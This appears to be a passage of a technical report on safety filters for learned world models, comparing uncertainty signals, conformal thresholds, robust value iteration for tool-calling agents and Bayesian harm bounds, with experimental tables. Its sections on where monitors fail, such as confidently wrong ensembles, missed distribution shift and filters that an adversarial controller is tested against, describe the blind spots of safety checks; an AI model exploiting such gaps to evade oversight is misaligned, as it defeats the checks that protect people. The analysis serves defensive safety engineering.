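A policy that uses only logged actions can still reach states the log barely covers, and a world model will produce a prediction there too. Engineers would like the safety check to recognise such predictions and stop relying on them. They have four kinds of signal to work with:

- Ensemble disagreement is the spread between several predictors that engineers train on the same log from different starting weights. Where the log has many examples, training pulls the predictors towards the same answer. Elsewhere, the starting weights still influence the predictions.
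- Density is an estimate of how common the proposed state–action pair is in the log.
- Distance is how far the pair lies from the nearest logged one.
- Observed prediction error is the difference between the predicted next state and the state the system observes after acting.

Engineers can calculate disagreement, density and distance before the system acts, but these signals measure how much evidence the log contains, not whether a prediction is right. In the earlier example of two worlds with the same log, engineers would get the same three values for the untried action in both worlds, although the action is safe in one and harmful in the other. The three signals also miss hidden confounding, as with the unrecorded alarm, because the action is common in the log.

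Some signals need only one model. Hansen and Wang decode a predicted latent into an image, encode it again and measure how much the latent has changed. They also measure how much a prediction still changes in the last steps of refining it from random noise, and how much predictions from different random noise differ. They divide each score by the amount of motion in the scene, because fast scenes raise all three. These scores had a rank correlation with rollout error of about 0.80 in magnitude.

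A model with a better score can be worse for planning. On the 10 new tasks, training on trajectories in which the agent did nothing improved the decode-and-encode score from 3.77 to 1.49 but made planning with the model worse.

### UNISafe

Junwon Seo, Kensuke Nakamura and Andrea Bajcsy built ensemble disagreement into a latent safety filter. Their method, UNISafe, which they describe in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, treats a very uncertain prediction as if it were a failure:

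1. Fit a world model to the log, with a classifier ℓ that is negative for known failures.
2. Train K extra predictors on the same logged transitions. Each one gives a normal distribution over the next latent, with a mean and a spread.
3. For a latent z and action a, calculate a score u from the disagreement between the K distributions.
4. Set a threshold ε from held-out trajectories.
5. Add u to the state, and replace the safety margin with min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}, where κ is a positive constant.
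6. Learn the reachability value V and a fallback policy with this new margin.

The score is the Jensen–Rényi divergence,

u = H(average of the K distributions) − average of the K values of H,

where H(p) = −log ∫ p(z)² dz is a form of entropy, which is larger for more spread-out distributions. The subtraction is meant to remove randomness that the predictors all expect, and leave the uncertainty due to lack of data. Suppose two predictors give the same spread σ for a single number, and their means differ by Δ. The score is then

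u = log[2 / (1 + exp(−Δ²/4σ²))].

With Δ = 1, u is 0.38 when σ = 0.5 but only 0.005 when σ = 5, because the random variation in both predictions is then much larger than the gap between them. The variance of the two means, a more common score, is the same in both cases.

To set ε, the researchers find, for each held-out trajectory, the level of u that only a small share of its steps exceed. They then choose an ε that is above this level for all but a small share of the trajectories. If both shares are 5%, at least 95% of new trajectories like those in the log will have u above ε on no more than 5% of their steps. This limits false alarms but not missed detections, because engineers have no unfamiliar transitions to calibrate on, and even a score drawn at random would satisfy the same guarantee.

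The filter then uses reachability to act on the score. V is negative wherever every course of action leads to a known failure or to a prediction whose score is above the threshold. The filter can therefore turn the robot back before it enters unfamiliar states, while the fallback policy is still operating in states the model predicts well.

In the first test, a simulated car failed if it went more than 0.6 metres from the centre line. The log held 1,000 safe trajectories that never did so. The researchers compared several scores, each with its own calibrated threshold:

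| Score | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Rényi divergence | 93% | 95% |
| Variance of the predicted means | 88% | 97% |
| Density of the latent and action | 98% | 87% |
| Density of the latent alone | 99% | 56% |

Using only the density of the latent state as a score worked poorly because a model often predicts a familiar-looking state after an unfamiliar action. The threshold mattered as much as the choice of score. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states UNISafe recognised from 95% to 43%. The test also suited the method because the unsafe region was the one missing from the log, so novelty was a good sign of danger.

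In the second, harder test, a simulated Franka robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The log held 3,000 trajectories with both safe and unsafe behaviour, and the researchers ran each filter from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Neither | Steps filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
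| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe, Jensen–Rényi divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, variance of the means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe, density | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |

Treating uncertainty as failure cut the failure rate by a third compared with filtering on known failures alone, but one in five trials still failed. The variance score led to slightly fewer failures but far more unfinished trials. The researchers also adapted CQL and COMBO, the conservative methods from earlier sections, to learn the safety value without an uncertainty score. These failed in 33% and 41% of trials, so general pessimism worked less well than identifying which transitions were unfamiliar.

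On a real Franka arm, the task was Jenga, in which a player takes a block from a tower without knocking it over. The log held 720 trajectories: 480 successes, 90 failures and 150 random movements without contact. When the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse, it collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the filter that used only known failures. UNISafe also let a human operator carry out the careful tilting the game requires.

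Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy note that their guarantee covers only how often familiar transitions trigger an alarm, not how often the robot fails. They also note that the world model can still mispredict a familiar transition. The ensemble they use to monitor the world model is separate from it, so disagreement among the ensemble's members may not match the world model's errors.

### Why predictors can agree on a wrong answer

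For any set of predictions of a single number,

average squared error = (average prediction − truth)² + spread²,

where the spread is the standard deviation of the predictions around their average. Disagreement measures only the spread. Suppose a car moves 10 centimetres per step throughout the log but now moves 15. If five predictors give answers between 9.9 and 10.1, their spread is less than 0.1 and their error is about 5.

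The predictors can share a large error for several reasons. They all learn from the same records, so they share the same omissions and mistakes. They usually have the same architecture and training loss, so they may extrapolate in the same direction. The environment can also change after logging ends. Adding more predictors gives a better estimate of their spread but does not reduce the error they share.

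In *When World Models Lie*, John Cao and Somil Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone that multiplied the car's speed by 1.5. UNISafe's disagreement score did not differ noticeably between positions inside and outside the zone, and it stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

The ensemble was "confidently wrong", as Cao and Bansal say, but the novelty score measured what it was designed to measure. The log contained plenty of evidence about these positions and steering actions, but all of it reflected the old speed, and a novelty score can't detect that good evidence has gone out of date.

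### How closely disagreement follows real error

One could test this report's question directly by removing some actions from a log, training an ensemble on the rest, and comparing the ensemble's disagreement with its actual error on the removed actions. The correlations mentioned so far, Singh's 0.90 for the ANYmal robot and Hansen and Wang's 0.80, both come from recorded trajectories, with no separate result for actions missing from the training data.

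*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) comes close to such a test. The researchers studied the recurrent state-space model, a common type of latent world model, on four simulated control tasks with five training runs each. They scored each transition by the disagreement among an ensemble of five predictors. In each run, they generated 50-step rollouts from the 10 starting states with the lowest disagreement and the 10 with the highest. They then decoded each predicted latent into body positions and ran the same actions in the simulator to see where the body would have gone.

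Prediction errors accumulated from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states, but disagreement did not rise with them. It stayed low from familiar states, while from unfamiliar ones it began high and quickly fell to the same low level. The rollouts seem to drift back towards latents common in the training data, whatever the real system would do. Berger and colleagues call this an attractor, and describe their visual evidence for it as an observation rather than a definitive finding. Predicted rewards were also systematically too high, perhaps because well-trained agents mostly record successful behaviour.

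This is consistent with the correlation of 0.80. Hansen and Wang compared many short sequences from 200 tasks, and a score can rank short sequences well without tracking how error grows within one long rollout. They also used a different architecture.

The attractor is a problem for any filter that learns its safety value from long rollouts. UNISafe is partly protected because its value depends on the worst moment of a trajectory, so one step with high disagreement counts even if later steps look familiar. But UNISafe does not detect a rollout that drifts from reality without ever crossing the disagreement threshold.

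The experiment can't show how disagreement behaves for unlogged actions, because the models learned from their agents' own interaction and the agents' trained policies chose the actions in these rollouts. Berger and colleagues also used disagreement to select the unfamiliar states, so that group could not include states where all five predictors agreed on a wrong answer.

### Adjusting the threshold after each observation

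Once the system has acted, it can compare the prediction with what happened. Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, uses these comparisons to adjust a threshold while the system is running. Let e_t be the error at step t, and let q_t be a threshold that the error should rarely exceed. A miss occurs when e_t > q_t. The method sets q_t to the (1 − α_t)-quantile of the past errors and updates α_t by

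α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − miss_t),

where α is the target rate of misses, λ is the step size, and miss_t is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers α_t by 0.04, which raises the threshold, and every other step raises α_t by 0.01. Four steps without a miss therefore cancel one miss, which is the balance at a rate of 20%.

The proof needs no assumption that new data resemble old data. If there are M misses in T steps, adding up the updates gives α_{T+1} = α_1 + λ(αT − M). When α_t reaches zero, the threshold becomes infinite and another miss is impossible, so α_t never falls below −λ. Therefore

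M ≤ αT + (α_1 + λ)/λ.

With a starting value of α_1 = 0.2, the bound allows at most 0.2T + 5 misses, or 15 in a run of 50 steps. It limits how many misses occur but not when, so all 15 could come just before a collision.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies this to a learned reachability filter. Its method, ACoFi, predicts the safety value Q of a proposed action, then calculates an updated value R from the observation that follows the action. The error is max(Q − R, 0), which is how much less safe the result was than predicted. ACoFi accepts the next action only if its predicted value exceeds the adaptive threshold plus a margin, so the filter becomes stricter after a run of results that were less safe than predicted.

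In a simulated car task with random changes in steering, a filter with a fixed threshold let the safety value fall too low on an average of 4.8 of about 600 steps per run. ACoFi reduced this to 1.7. In a harder driving task, the safety value fell too low on 140 of 1,000 steps with the fixed threshold and on 20 with ACoFi, which had a target of 10%. But the policy reached far fewer goals with either filter, 1.2 per run with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with ACoFi, compared with 5.9 without a filter.

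These violations are steps on which the learned safety value was too low, not collisions. The long-run guarantee also concerns this learned value, so if the value is wrong, both the test and the guarantee can miss real danger. Huriot and colleagues call their guarantee soft and don't certify the fallback policy.

Cao and Bansal found this weakness in the slippery zone. ACoFi's error stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, so its threshold did not change and the car crashed. The car was moving 50% faster than the model predicted, but Q and R both came from a value function that had learned from the wrong speed, so comparing them only checked that function against itself.

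### Cao and Bansal's filter

Cao and Bansal measure the error in the predicted state instead of the error in the safety value. At each step, their filter compares the predicted latent ẑ_t with the latent z_t that the encoder produces from the new observation:

e_t = ‖z_t − ẑ_t‖.

Adaptive conformal inference uses past errors to set a radius q for the next step. The filter searches by gradient descent for the latent with the lowest safety value within q of the next prediction. It accepts the action if the lowest value it finds is above a threshold.

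Suppose the predicted latent has a safety value of 0.30, the threshold is 0.15, and the value falls by at most 0.1 per unit of distance. Within a radius of 1, the value is at least 0.20, so the filter accepts the action. Within a radius of 2, it could be as low as 0.10, so the filter may switch to the fallback policy.

A very large radius would include latents that don't correspond to any physical situation, so the researchers cap it at q_max, which they calibrate on held-out trajectories. The radius starts at this cap and can shrink as observations accumulate. When the car entered the slippery zone, the latent error rose sharply, the radius grew, and the fallback policy steered the car away in time.

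If α_t is 0.2 when the dynamics change, up to five large errors in a row may occur before the radius reaches its maximum. At ten actions per second, that is half a second.

The paper's theorem combines the cap with the adaptive radius. With the settings for a simulated robot arm, it guarantees with 95% probability that the error exceeds the radius on at most 30% of steps, plus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer. For a run of 100 steps, that term is 17 percentage points. With the settings for the real robot, the probability falls to 75% and the limit rises to 45% of steps, again plus a term that shrinks with the length of the run. These limits on prediction error are weak and do not imply any limit on accidents.

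Even these limits can be unreliable if the calibration set lacks recovery actions. If the model predicts the outcomes of those actions badly, q_max may be too small just when the fallback policy has taken over. The method can also miss dangers that the latent doesn't represent. If the encoder leaves out a block's position, as in the maze experiment, the predicted and observed latents can match while the block is somewhere dangerous.

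The simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Its world model learned from 3,000 trajectories, 1,286 of them failures. Under normal conditions, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the other methods'. Cao and Bansal then delayed the camera images or changed the time step so that the model's predictions no longer matched the observations. In these tests their filter had the highest success rate, but UNISafe had fewer failures. UNISafe's disagreement score, which had been too low for the car, crossed its threshold so often for the arm that the fallback policy kept taking over and the robot stalled.

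### Planning for the worst plausible outcome

A filter can also prepare for bad outcomes before it observes any error. The same action can have different results because of things the robot can't see, such as the amount of oil on a spatula. A world model that predicts a distribution over next latents already represents some of this variation. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) introduces LUCID, which trains an adversary to change the predicted distribution so that the outcome is as unsafe as possible, while a safety policy learns to cope with these changes.

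The adversary may only choose a distribution p that meets two conditions:

- The Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to the model's own prediction, a measure of how much two distributions differ, is at most a calibrated limit.
- No more than a small share of the latents drawn from p are unlike those in the training data.

In a simulated car task, random disturbances could push the car by up to 0.3 metres per second in each direction. A filter that averaged over the model's predictions classified 34% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 7% for LUCID. Without the condition on unfamiliar latents, the adversary produced impossible accidents, and the filter classified 76% of safe states as unsafe.

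Seo and Bajcsy also replaced the divergence with ordinary distance between latents, the measure Cao and Bansal use for their radius. In the car task with random pushes, this version missed 25% of unsafe states. In another task, where the steering randomly reversed, it classified 79% of safe states as unsafe. The experiment shows that a short distance in latent space can be a poor guide to what is physically possible, though it doesn't test Cao and Bansal's filter, which adjusts its radius during use.

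LUCID reduced one policy's failure rate from 54% to 19% and raised its success rate from 44% to 73% in a simulated task where an arm slides one block onto another, with varying mass and friction. The researchers also replayed 100 successful human demonstrations under 20 physical settings each. Only 10 demonstrations avoided failure in every setting without a filter, compared with 77 with LUCID. Much of this improvement came from stopping, since the success rate over all replays rose only from 33% to 34%. LUCID also reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13% on a real robot that had to serve a fried egg without dropping or flipping it.

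The training data contained the same kinds of disturbance as these tests. An adversary that stays near the model's predictions is unlikely to produce a speed increase that never occurred in the log. LUCID also excludes unfamiliar outcomes as implausible, whereas UNISafe counts them as failures. If an untried action leads to a kind of accident that the log doesn't contain, LUCID may therefore exclude that accident from the outcomes its adversary can choose.

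### Which failures each signal can catch

Cao and Bansal's test on a real Franka arm separates an unfamiliar action from a change in how observations relate to predictions. The robot had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed 20 failed and 20 successful throws in each of three conditions with each of four filters, for 480 runs. Under normal conditions, every filter prevented many of the failures.

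In the second condition, the robot suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan. UNISafe prevented many of the resulting failures because its predictors disagreed about the unfamiliar movement. Cao and Bansal's filter also did well, but ACoFi and a filter with a fixed threshold mostly failed to prevent them. A novelty signal is most useful here because it can raise an alarm before the robot makes the movement.

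In the third condition, the world model received camera images ten steps old, a delay of about two thirds of a second. Cao and Bansal's filter rescued twice as many throws as the best of the other filters. Cao and Bansal suggest that the old images still looked like logged ones, so UNISafe's predictors continued to agree with one another. The mismatch appeared only when the filter compared predictions with observations. The test replayed fixed action sequences, so it doesn't show how a policy would respond after a rescue.

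Neither kind of signal can prevent a confident, irreversible first error. Suppose a log contains 1,000 deletions by a software agent, all harmless because a nightly backup existed. Someone then turns off the backup, but the recorded state doesn't include this change. The predictors agree that the next deletion is harmless, the action is common in the log, and its distance from the nearest logged example is zero. The prediction error will be large, but the system can calculate it only after the file is gone. Adaptive calibration could then make the agent more careful about later deletions. Preventing the first loss would require a separate check that a backup exists, and an engineer would have to know to add it, because nothing in the log shows that the backup mattered.

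## Guarantees that hold for actions missing from the log

Even with no accident in the log, an engineer who knew that somebody might turn off the backup could have built a check that refused the deletion. Robust methods use this kind of knowledge. They consider every model that fits the data and satisfies the engineers' stated assumptions, rather than a single fitted model, and accept an action only if its risk is low enough in all of them.

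Let C be the set of models, T the horizon and ε the highest acceptable risk. The requirement is

max over P' in C of Pr(s_t is unsafe for some t ≤ T, if P' is true) ≤ ε.

If the real dynamics P belong to C, the real risk can't exceed the worst risk in C, so it is at most ε, even for actions missing from the log. In the example of two worlds with the same log, C contains both, so the check rejects the untried action unless the engineers know something that rules out the harmful world.

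The real dynamics can still lie outside C if the logged outcomes are unusual by chance, although statistical methods can limit how often this happens. The real dynamics can also lie outside C if an assumption is false, and the log may contain no evidence of the error.

### From counts to a set of models

Baheri and Wei build such a set for agents that call software tools. For each state–action pair, engineers first list every next state that could follow. The log then narrows down the probabilities of these outcomes.

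The number of times a pair occurs in the log can depend on its outcomes. If an agent gives up on a tool after its first failure, the number of recorded calls depends on when that failure came, and a confidence interval for a fixed number of calls no longer applies. Baheri and Wei avoid this by fixing a sample size n for each pair before anyone looks at the log and using exactly the first n outcomes. If engineers have already examined the log, they need held-out data or a different kind of confidence bound.

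If a pair occurs fewer than n times, its set is unrestricted, which means that it contains every probability distribution over the listed outcomes. Otherwise, let P̂ be the proportions among the n outcomes. The set contains every distribution q over the listed outcomes that satisfies

Σ |q(s') − P̂(s')| ≤ β, with β = √[(2/n) ln((2^k − 2)R/δ)].

Here k is the number of listed outcomes, R is the number of pairs, and δ is the allowed probability that any set fails to contain the true probabilities. For any group of outcomes, the chance that the recorded proportion is at least β/2 below the true probability is at most e^(−nβ²/2). Each pair has 2^k − 2 groups, excluding the empty group and the group of all outcomes. Adding the bounds for all groups and pairs gives (2^k − 2)R e^(−nβ²/2), and setting this equal to δ and solving for β gives the formula.

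With n = 4,000, k = 3, R = 96 and δ = 0.05, β is about 0.068. The sum of absolute differences is twice the total variation distance, so a model in the set can move up to 3.4 percentage points of probability from safe outcomes to dangerous ones.

The general formula is very cautious about rare harm. If a listed harmful outcome never occurs in 4,000 calls, the set still allows it a probability of 3.4%. A bound designed for outcomes that never occurred would give ln(96/0.05)/4,000, or about 0.19%. A filter that uses the general formula can therefore refuse calls that the data would justify.

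### Robust value iteration

The next step is to find the worst risk over the whole task. Let W_k(s) be the highest probability of harm within k more calls, starting from state s. W_0 is 1 for unsafe states and 0 for all others. Harm is permanent, so W_k stays at 1 in unsafe states, and it stays at 0 after HALT. For every other state,

W_k(s) = max_a max_q Σ q(s') W_{k−1}(s'),

where a ranges over the calls that the filter permits in s, and q over the set for (s,a). The maximum over q is easy to compute. Sort the outcomes by W_{k−1}, then move up to β/2 of the probability from the least dangerous to the most dangerous. For an unrestricted set, put all the probability on the worst listed outcome.

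In the file-system sandbox from the first section, the log contains no case in which the agent gives itself write access to production before confirmation or writes there without confirmation, so both calls have unrestricted sets. Let B be the state in which the agent has access but no confirmation. A write from B may cause harm, so W_1(B) = 1. The change of permissions may lead to B, so W_2 is also 1 in the state before it. A check of the next state alone would accept the change of permissions because B itself is harmless, but robust value iteration finds the danger two calls ahead.

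By the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the log, the real risk is at most W_k(s) for every state s, every k up to T and every controller that makes only permitted calls. The proof is by induction on k, and W_0 is correct by definition. Suppose W_{k−1} is at least as high as the worst real risk in every state. The real distribution for each pair is one of the distributions q, so the maximum over q is at least as high as the real risk of that call. W_k also takes the maximum over a, so the bound holds for whichever call the controller makes.

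This bound holds even if the controller uses the full history, chooses at random or tries to cause harm, so the search that defeated a calibrated threshold in the section on planning can't defeat it. Engineers can also replace one language model with another without recalculating anything, and they can use the same log to choose the filter, because the sets don't depend on which calls the filter permits.

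To choose a filter, Baheri and Wei start by permitting every call, then forbid calls one at a time until W_T at the starting state is at most ε. The main version of the procedure favours removals that reduce the risk a lot and that a goal-directed agent would rarely notice. It always ends with a filter that meets the limit, although in the worst case that filter permits only HALT.

### Tests on a grid and in the sandbox

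Baheri and Wei first tested the certificate on a 7-by-7 grid, where they knew the true probabilities. An agent has 16 moves to cross between opposite corners without entering a 3-by-3 unsafe block in the middle, and each move slips with probability 0.16. Without a filter, the worst controller enters the block almost every time.

The experiment used 100 separate logs of 2,500 episodes and another 100 of 12,000, with a filter built from each at a risk limit of 10%. In all 200 datasets, the real worst-case risk did not exceed the certified risk or the limit. With δ = 0.05, the theorem would have allowed about five failures per hundred, so the sets are wider than necessary. The average certified risk was 7.6% with the smaller logs and 7.4% with the larger ones, while the average real risk was 0.2% and 0.8%. The real risk rose with more data because narrower sets let the filter permit more moves.

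The fixed budget makes the filter much more restrictive. One filter built from 12,000 episodes forbade 50.5% of the state–action pairs, but it would have forbidden 25.5% if the method could have used the observations it discarded.

Baheri and Wei also used the sandbox log, which contains no harmful event, to compare several filters over 200 random seeds. The first row is the filter that the first section described:

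| Filter | Certified risk | Risk with an adversary | Pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted model treated as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forbid pairs seen fewer than 10 times | none given | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian intervals | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Robust sets | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

The count threshold forbids about 77 of the 96 pairs (80.2%), and the robust filter forbids about four (4.2%). Both treat rarely logged calls as uncertain, but the robust filter still permits such a call if no outcome on its list can lead to harm. Almost all of the difference therefore comes from what the engineers knew about the software, and none of it from the log.

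The scripted agent completed its task in 99% of episodes with every filter, because it never needed the calls the filters forbade. Six language-model controllers were also tested behind the robust filter for 150 episodes each, and none caused harm. Baheri and Wei designed both environments, which made it unusually easy for them to supply complete lists.

### What the certificate assumes

A recorded outcome that isn't on the list proves the list incomplete, but no log can prove it complete. If an outcome follows one call in 10,000, there is a 67% chance that 4,000 calls contain no example of it, and the log provides no test for a call that nobody has made. Engineers can add outcomes when in doubt, because the theorem still holds if the list is too long. But if they listed every state for every call, the filter would have to treat any call short of its budget as one that could lead straight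 to harm and forbid it, much as the count threshold does.

The state must also contain everything about the past that affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei test this by checking whether the outcome of a call in a given state depends on which states came before. They found no significant difference for any of the 15 sandbox state-call pairs with enough data. When they removed the fact about confirmation from the state, the test detected a difference in four of seven pairs. The test can reveal a bad description of the state, but it covers only logged pairs and the kind of history that engineers think to examine.

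The unrecorded alarm from the section on logs would pass this test if it came on independently of the previous state. After 8,000 harmless restarts, the formula for a single pair with two outcomes bounds the risk at 1.5%, but the planner's real risk was 20%. More data would shrink the set and leave the true value further outside it.

Engineers can allow for some missing history if they can bound its effect. If the history changes the probabilities of the next states by at most η, measured by the sum of absolute differences, then widening every set by η keeps the theorem valid and raises the certified risk by at most Tη/2. With ten calls (T = 10), an η of 0.01 could use up a risk limit of 5%. Engineers can estimate η from a log, but the log can't establish the maximum over all histories.

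HALT must lead to safety from every harmless state. A recorded halt followed by harm would refute this, but a log of competent agents may contain few halts. For a car on a motorway, even finding an action that could serve as HALT is difficult.

Finally, the environment must stay the same and respond in the same way to every controller. Engineers can look for changes between the early and late parts of a log, but they can't tell from it whether next month's software update will change the environment. The environment may also respond differently to a new controller than to the one in the log. For example, a colleague who questions unusual requests from a new assistant may approve the same requests from a trusted one.

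### Continuous states and latent models

A robot's states and actions don't form a short list, and most pairs occur once or not at all. Engineers then need an assumption about how the model's error changes between nearby pairs. Suppose the error is 0.02 at the nearest logged pair, changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, and the proposed pair is 0.3 away. Its error is then at most

0.02 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.17.

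A robust check must cover every next state within 0.17 of the prediction. Over a longer plan, it must carry this whole region forward at each step, so the region can grow just as rollout error can.

This is the smoothness assumption from the section on logs, applied to the model's error, so we can use the log to refute the figure of 0.5 but not to confirm it. Staying near the data also becomes much harder as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose every state–action pair is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and the distance between two pairs is the largest difference between corresponding numbers. Placing a logged pair within 0.3 of every possible pair then takes at least 2^d logged pairs, which is about a million for d = 20 and about 10^15 for d = 50.

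Working with a latent reduces the number of dimensions, but a guarantee about the latent then has to carry over to the real system. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, show when it does. They use a barrier function h, a score for each latent, and a controller that keeps the score from falling too quickly in the model:

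h(next latent) ≥ (1 − α) h(present latent), with 0 < α ≤ 1.

Let γ be the largest distance between the latent that the model predicts and the latent that the encoder produces from the real next state. If h changes by at most L per unit of distance, the real system satisfies

h(next latent) ≥ (1 − α) h(present latent) − Lγ.

If the current score is at least −Lγ/α, the next is at least −(1 − α)Lγ/α − Lγ, which equals −Lγ/α. A score that starts at or above this level therefore never falls below it. With L = 1, γ = 0.02 and α = 0.1, the level is −0.2. The real system is then safe if every unsafe state has a latent that scores below −0.2.

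The quantity γ is a maximum over all relevant states, including those missing from the log. Lutkus and colleagues trained their model of a simulated cart and pole by minimising average errors over a dataset, and a low average doesn't bound the maximum. The guarantee also applies only to one particular controller, whereas Baheri and Wei's applies to every controller behind the filter.

Even γ = 0 isn't enough if safe and unsafe states share a latent. *Latent Safety Filters* adds a second margin for this problem. For each latent, choose one reachable state as a reference. Let D be the most by which true safety can drop between the reference and another reachable state with the same latent. If the score never exceeds the true safety of the reference state, then

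true safety ≥ h(latent) − D.

In one small example, the score is 0.5 and D is 0.4, so true safety is at least 0.1. If true safety changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance between states that share a latent, D is at most that amount times the largest distance between two such states.

D can also be infinite, and then no certificate is possible. The paper shows this with the cart and pole, using an encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and its rate of change. Without friction, the pole's motion depends on the force on the cart but not on the cart's position, so the latent model can be exact. In two simulated runs with identical latents and actions, the cart ran off opposite ends of its track, after 1.8 seconds in one and 9.0 seconds in the other. A monitor that receives only the latents and actions can't distinguish them.

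The researchers then trained 30 pairs of encoders, requiring one encoder in each pair to keep the cart's position recoverable from the latent. This reduced the median estimate of D from 0.80 to 0.03. The average model error was slightly higher with the requirement, so engineers who compared the encoders by model error alone would have had no reason to prefer the ones with lower D. At the setting used for the main comparison, the estimated margins left some usable safe region for 29 of the 30 encoders trained with the requirement, but for none of the 29 ordinary encoders that kept the cart on its track. All the encoders received the physical state instead of images. The estimates came from samples, so the researchers don't treat them as certificates.

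### Planning with calibrated error sets

Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, use conformal calibration to build error sets for a whole plan. Their method works as follows:

1. Fit a latent model to a log of images and actions, and train a network to predict the typical size and direction of its errors.
2. Use held-out transitions to scale the error sets so that each one-step error falls outside its set with probability at most δ/T.
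3. Plan T actions together with a feedback rule that corrects deviations, and calculate the region of latents that errors inside the sets could produce at each step. These regions form a tube around the plan.
4. Accept the plan only if the tube stays where a calibrated classifier predicts safety and where most of the calibration latents lie.

The chance that any of the T errors falls outside its set is at most T × δ/T = δ, even if the errors depend on one another. The feedback also keeps the tube narrower than the spread of a rollout without corrections. Splitting δ over the steps requires more calibration data. The method needs at least T/δ − 1 transitions, which is 399 for 20 steps at δ = 5% and 49,999 for 50 steps at δ = 0.1%.

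The researchers tested the method in three simulations. In Reacher, a jointed arm had to keep one angle within limits. In Cube, a gripper had to stay below nine centimetres while carrying a cube. In Rope, two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle. The table shows the share of trials without a violation. The latent filter is Nakamura and colleagues' method, described in the section on one-step rules.

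| Planner | Reacher | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Same constraints, no tubes | 100% | 31% | 69% |
| Latent filter | 100% | 0% | 37% |
| No safety constraints | 0% | 0% | 54% |

The tubes clearly helped in Cube and Rope, and the full method still reached the goal safely in 89% of the Rope trials. But each of the full method's figures comes from only 35 trials. Even if all 35 were safe, the true violation rate could be as high as 8% at 95% confidence. The classifier also learned from images that the researchers had generated and labelled in a simulator, half of them safe and half unsafe, which a log of careful operators wouldn't provide.

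The theorem assumes that each error during execution is exchangeable with the calibration errors. Nath and colleagues support this assumption by collecting calibration data from varied starting points and goals, but their planner still selects actions by optimisation, which may violate it. The last step doesn't solve this problem because it restricts only the latents, not the combinations of latent and action. A plan can therefore reach a familiar state and take an action that nobody ever took there. The allowed range of each control limits how extreme that action can be, but the action may still be missing from the log for that state.

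### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a similar structure for AI systems in general. In their position paper, a guaranteed safe system needs:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings and may be a set of models or a probability distribution over them;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
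- a verifier, which produces a proof or a bound on the risk that the system violates the specification, relative to the world model.

Baheri and Wei's method has this form on a small scale. Its sets of distributions are the world model, the unsafe states define the specification, and value iteration is the verifier.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't provide strong guarantees, because tests rely on their conditions resembling those in use. A million miles without an intervention suggests that a self-driving car rarely fails, but other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. The paper also compares AI with bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within the decade when built in the 1870s, before better engineering theory brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is rather generous to the proposal, because engineers can measure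 loads and the strength of steel, but nobody has an equally reliable theory of how people and institutions will respond to an AI system.

### The Bayesian harm bound

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use a probability distribution over theories as the world model. Each theory describes how the data arise and gives a probability of harm for each action. Each theory also has a prior probability, which Bayesian updating turns into a posterior probability as data arrive.

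Averaging the predicted harm over all theories can hide a correct warning from one of the less probable ones. Bengio and colleagues instead use the highest prediction among the theories that remain plausible. They sort the theories from most to least probable, and keep a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those before it. An invented example with α = 0.05 shows how this works:

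| Theory | Posterior | Posterior needed | Kept? | Predicted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 3.0% | yes | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 4.5% | yes | 1% |
| C | 8% | 4.9% | yes | 30% |
| D | 2% | 5.0% | no | 90% |

The average predicted harm is 4.6%, but the bound is 30%, because theory C is still plausible.

Let p be the prior probability of the true theory. If α < δp, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays in the set at all times and the bound is at least as high as the real probability of harm. This is because data from the true theory rarely count heavily against it. The chance that its posterior ever falls below δp is at most δ, and a posterior of at least δp exceeds α, which keeps the theory in the set.

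α may need to be very small. With 1,024 equally probable theories and 95% confidence, it must be below 0.00005, so the check has to include very improbable theories.

In the two-world example, a harmful world with a prior of 1% keeps that probability whatever the log contains. If α is at most 0.01, that world stays in the set and the check rejects the untried action. With a larger α, the check discards the harmful world and accepts the action, even though the log contains no evidence against that world. Whether the check accepts an action missing from the log therefore depends on the choice of prior and α.

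The paper also has a simpler result that doesn't need α, for independent observations from a fixed distribution. But it assumes that any two theories predict different distributions of observations. The two worlds predict the same distribution of logs, so this result doesn't cover them.

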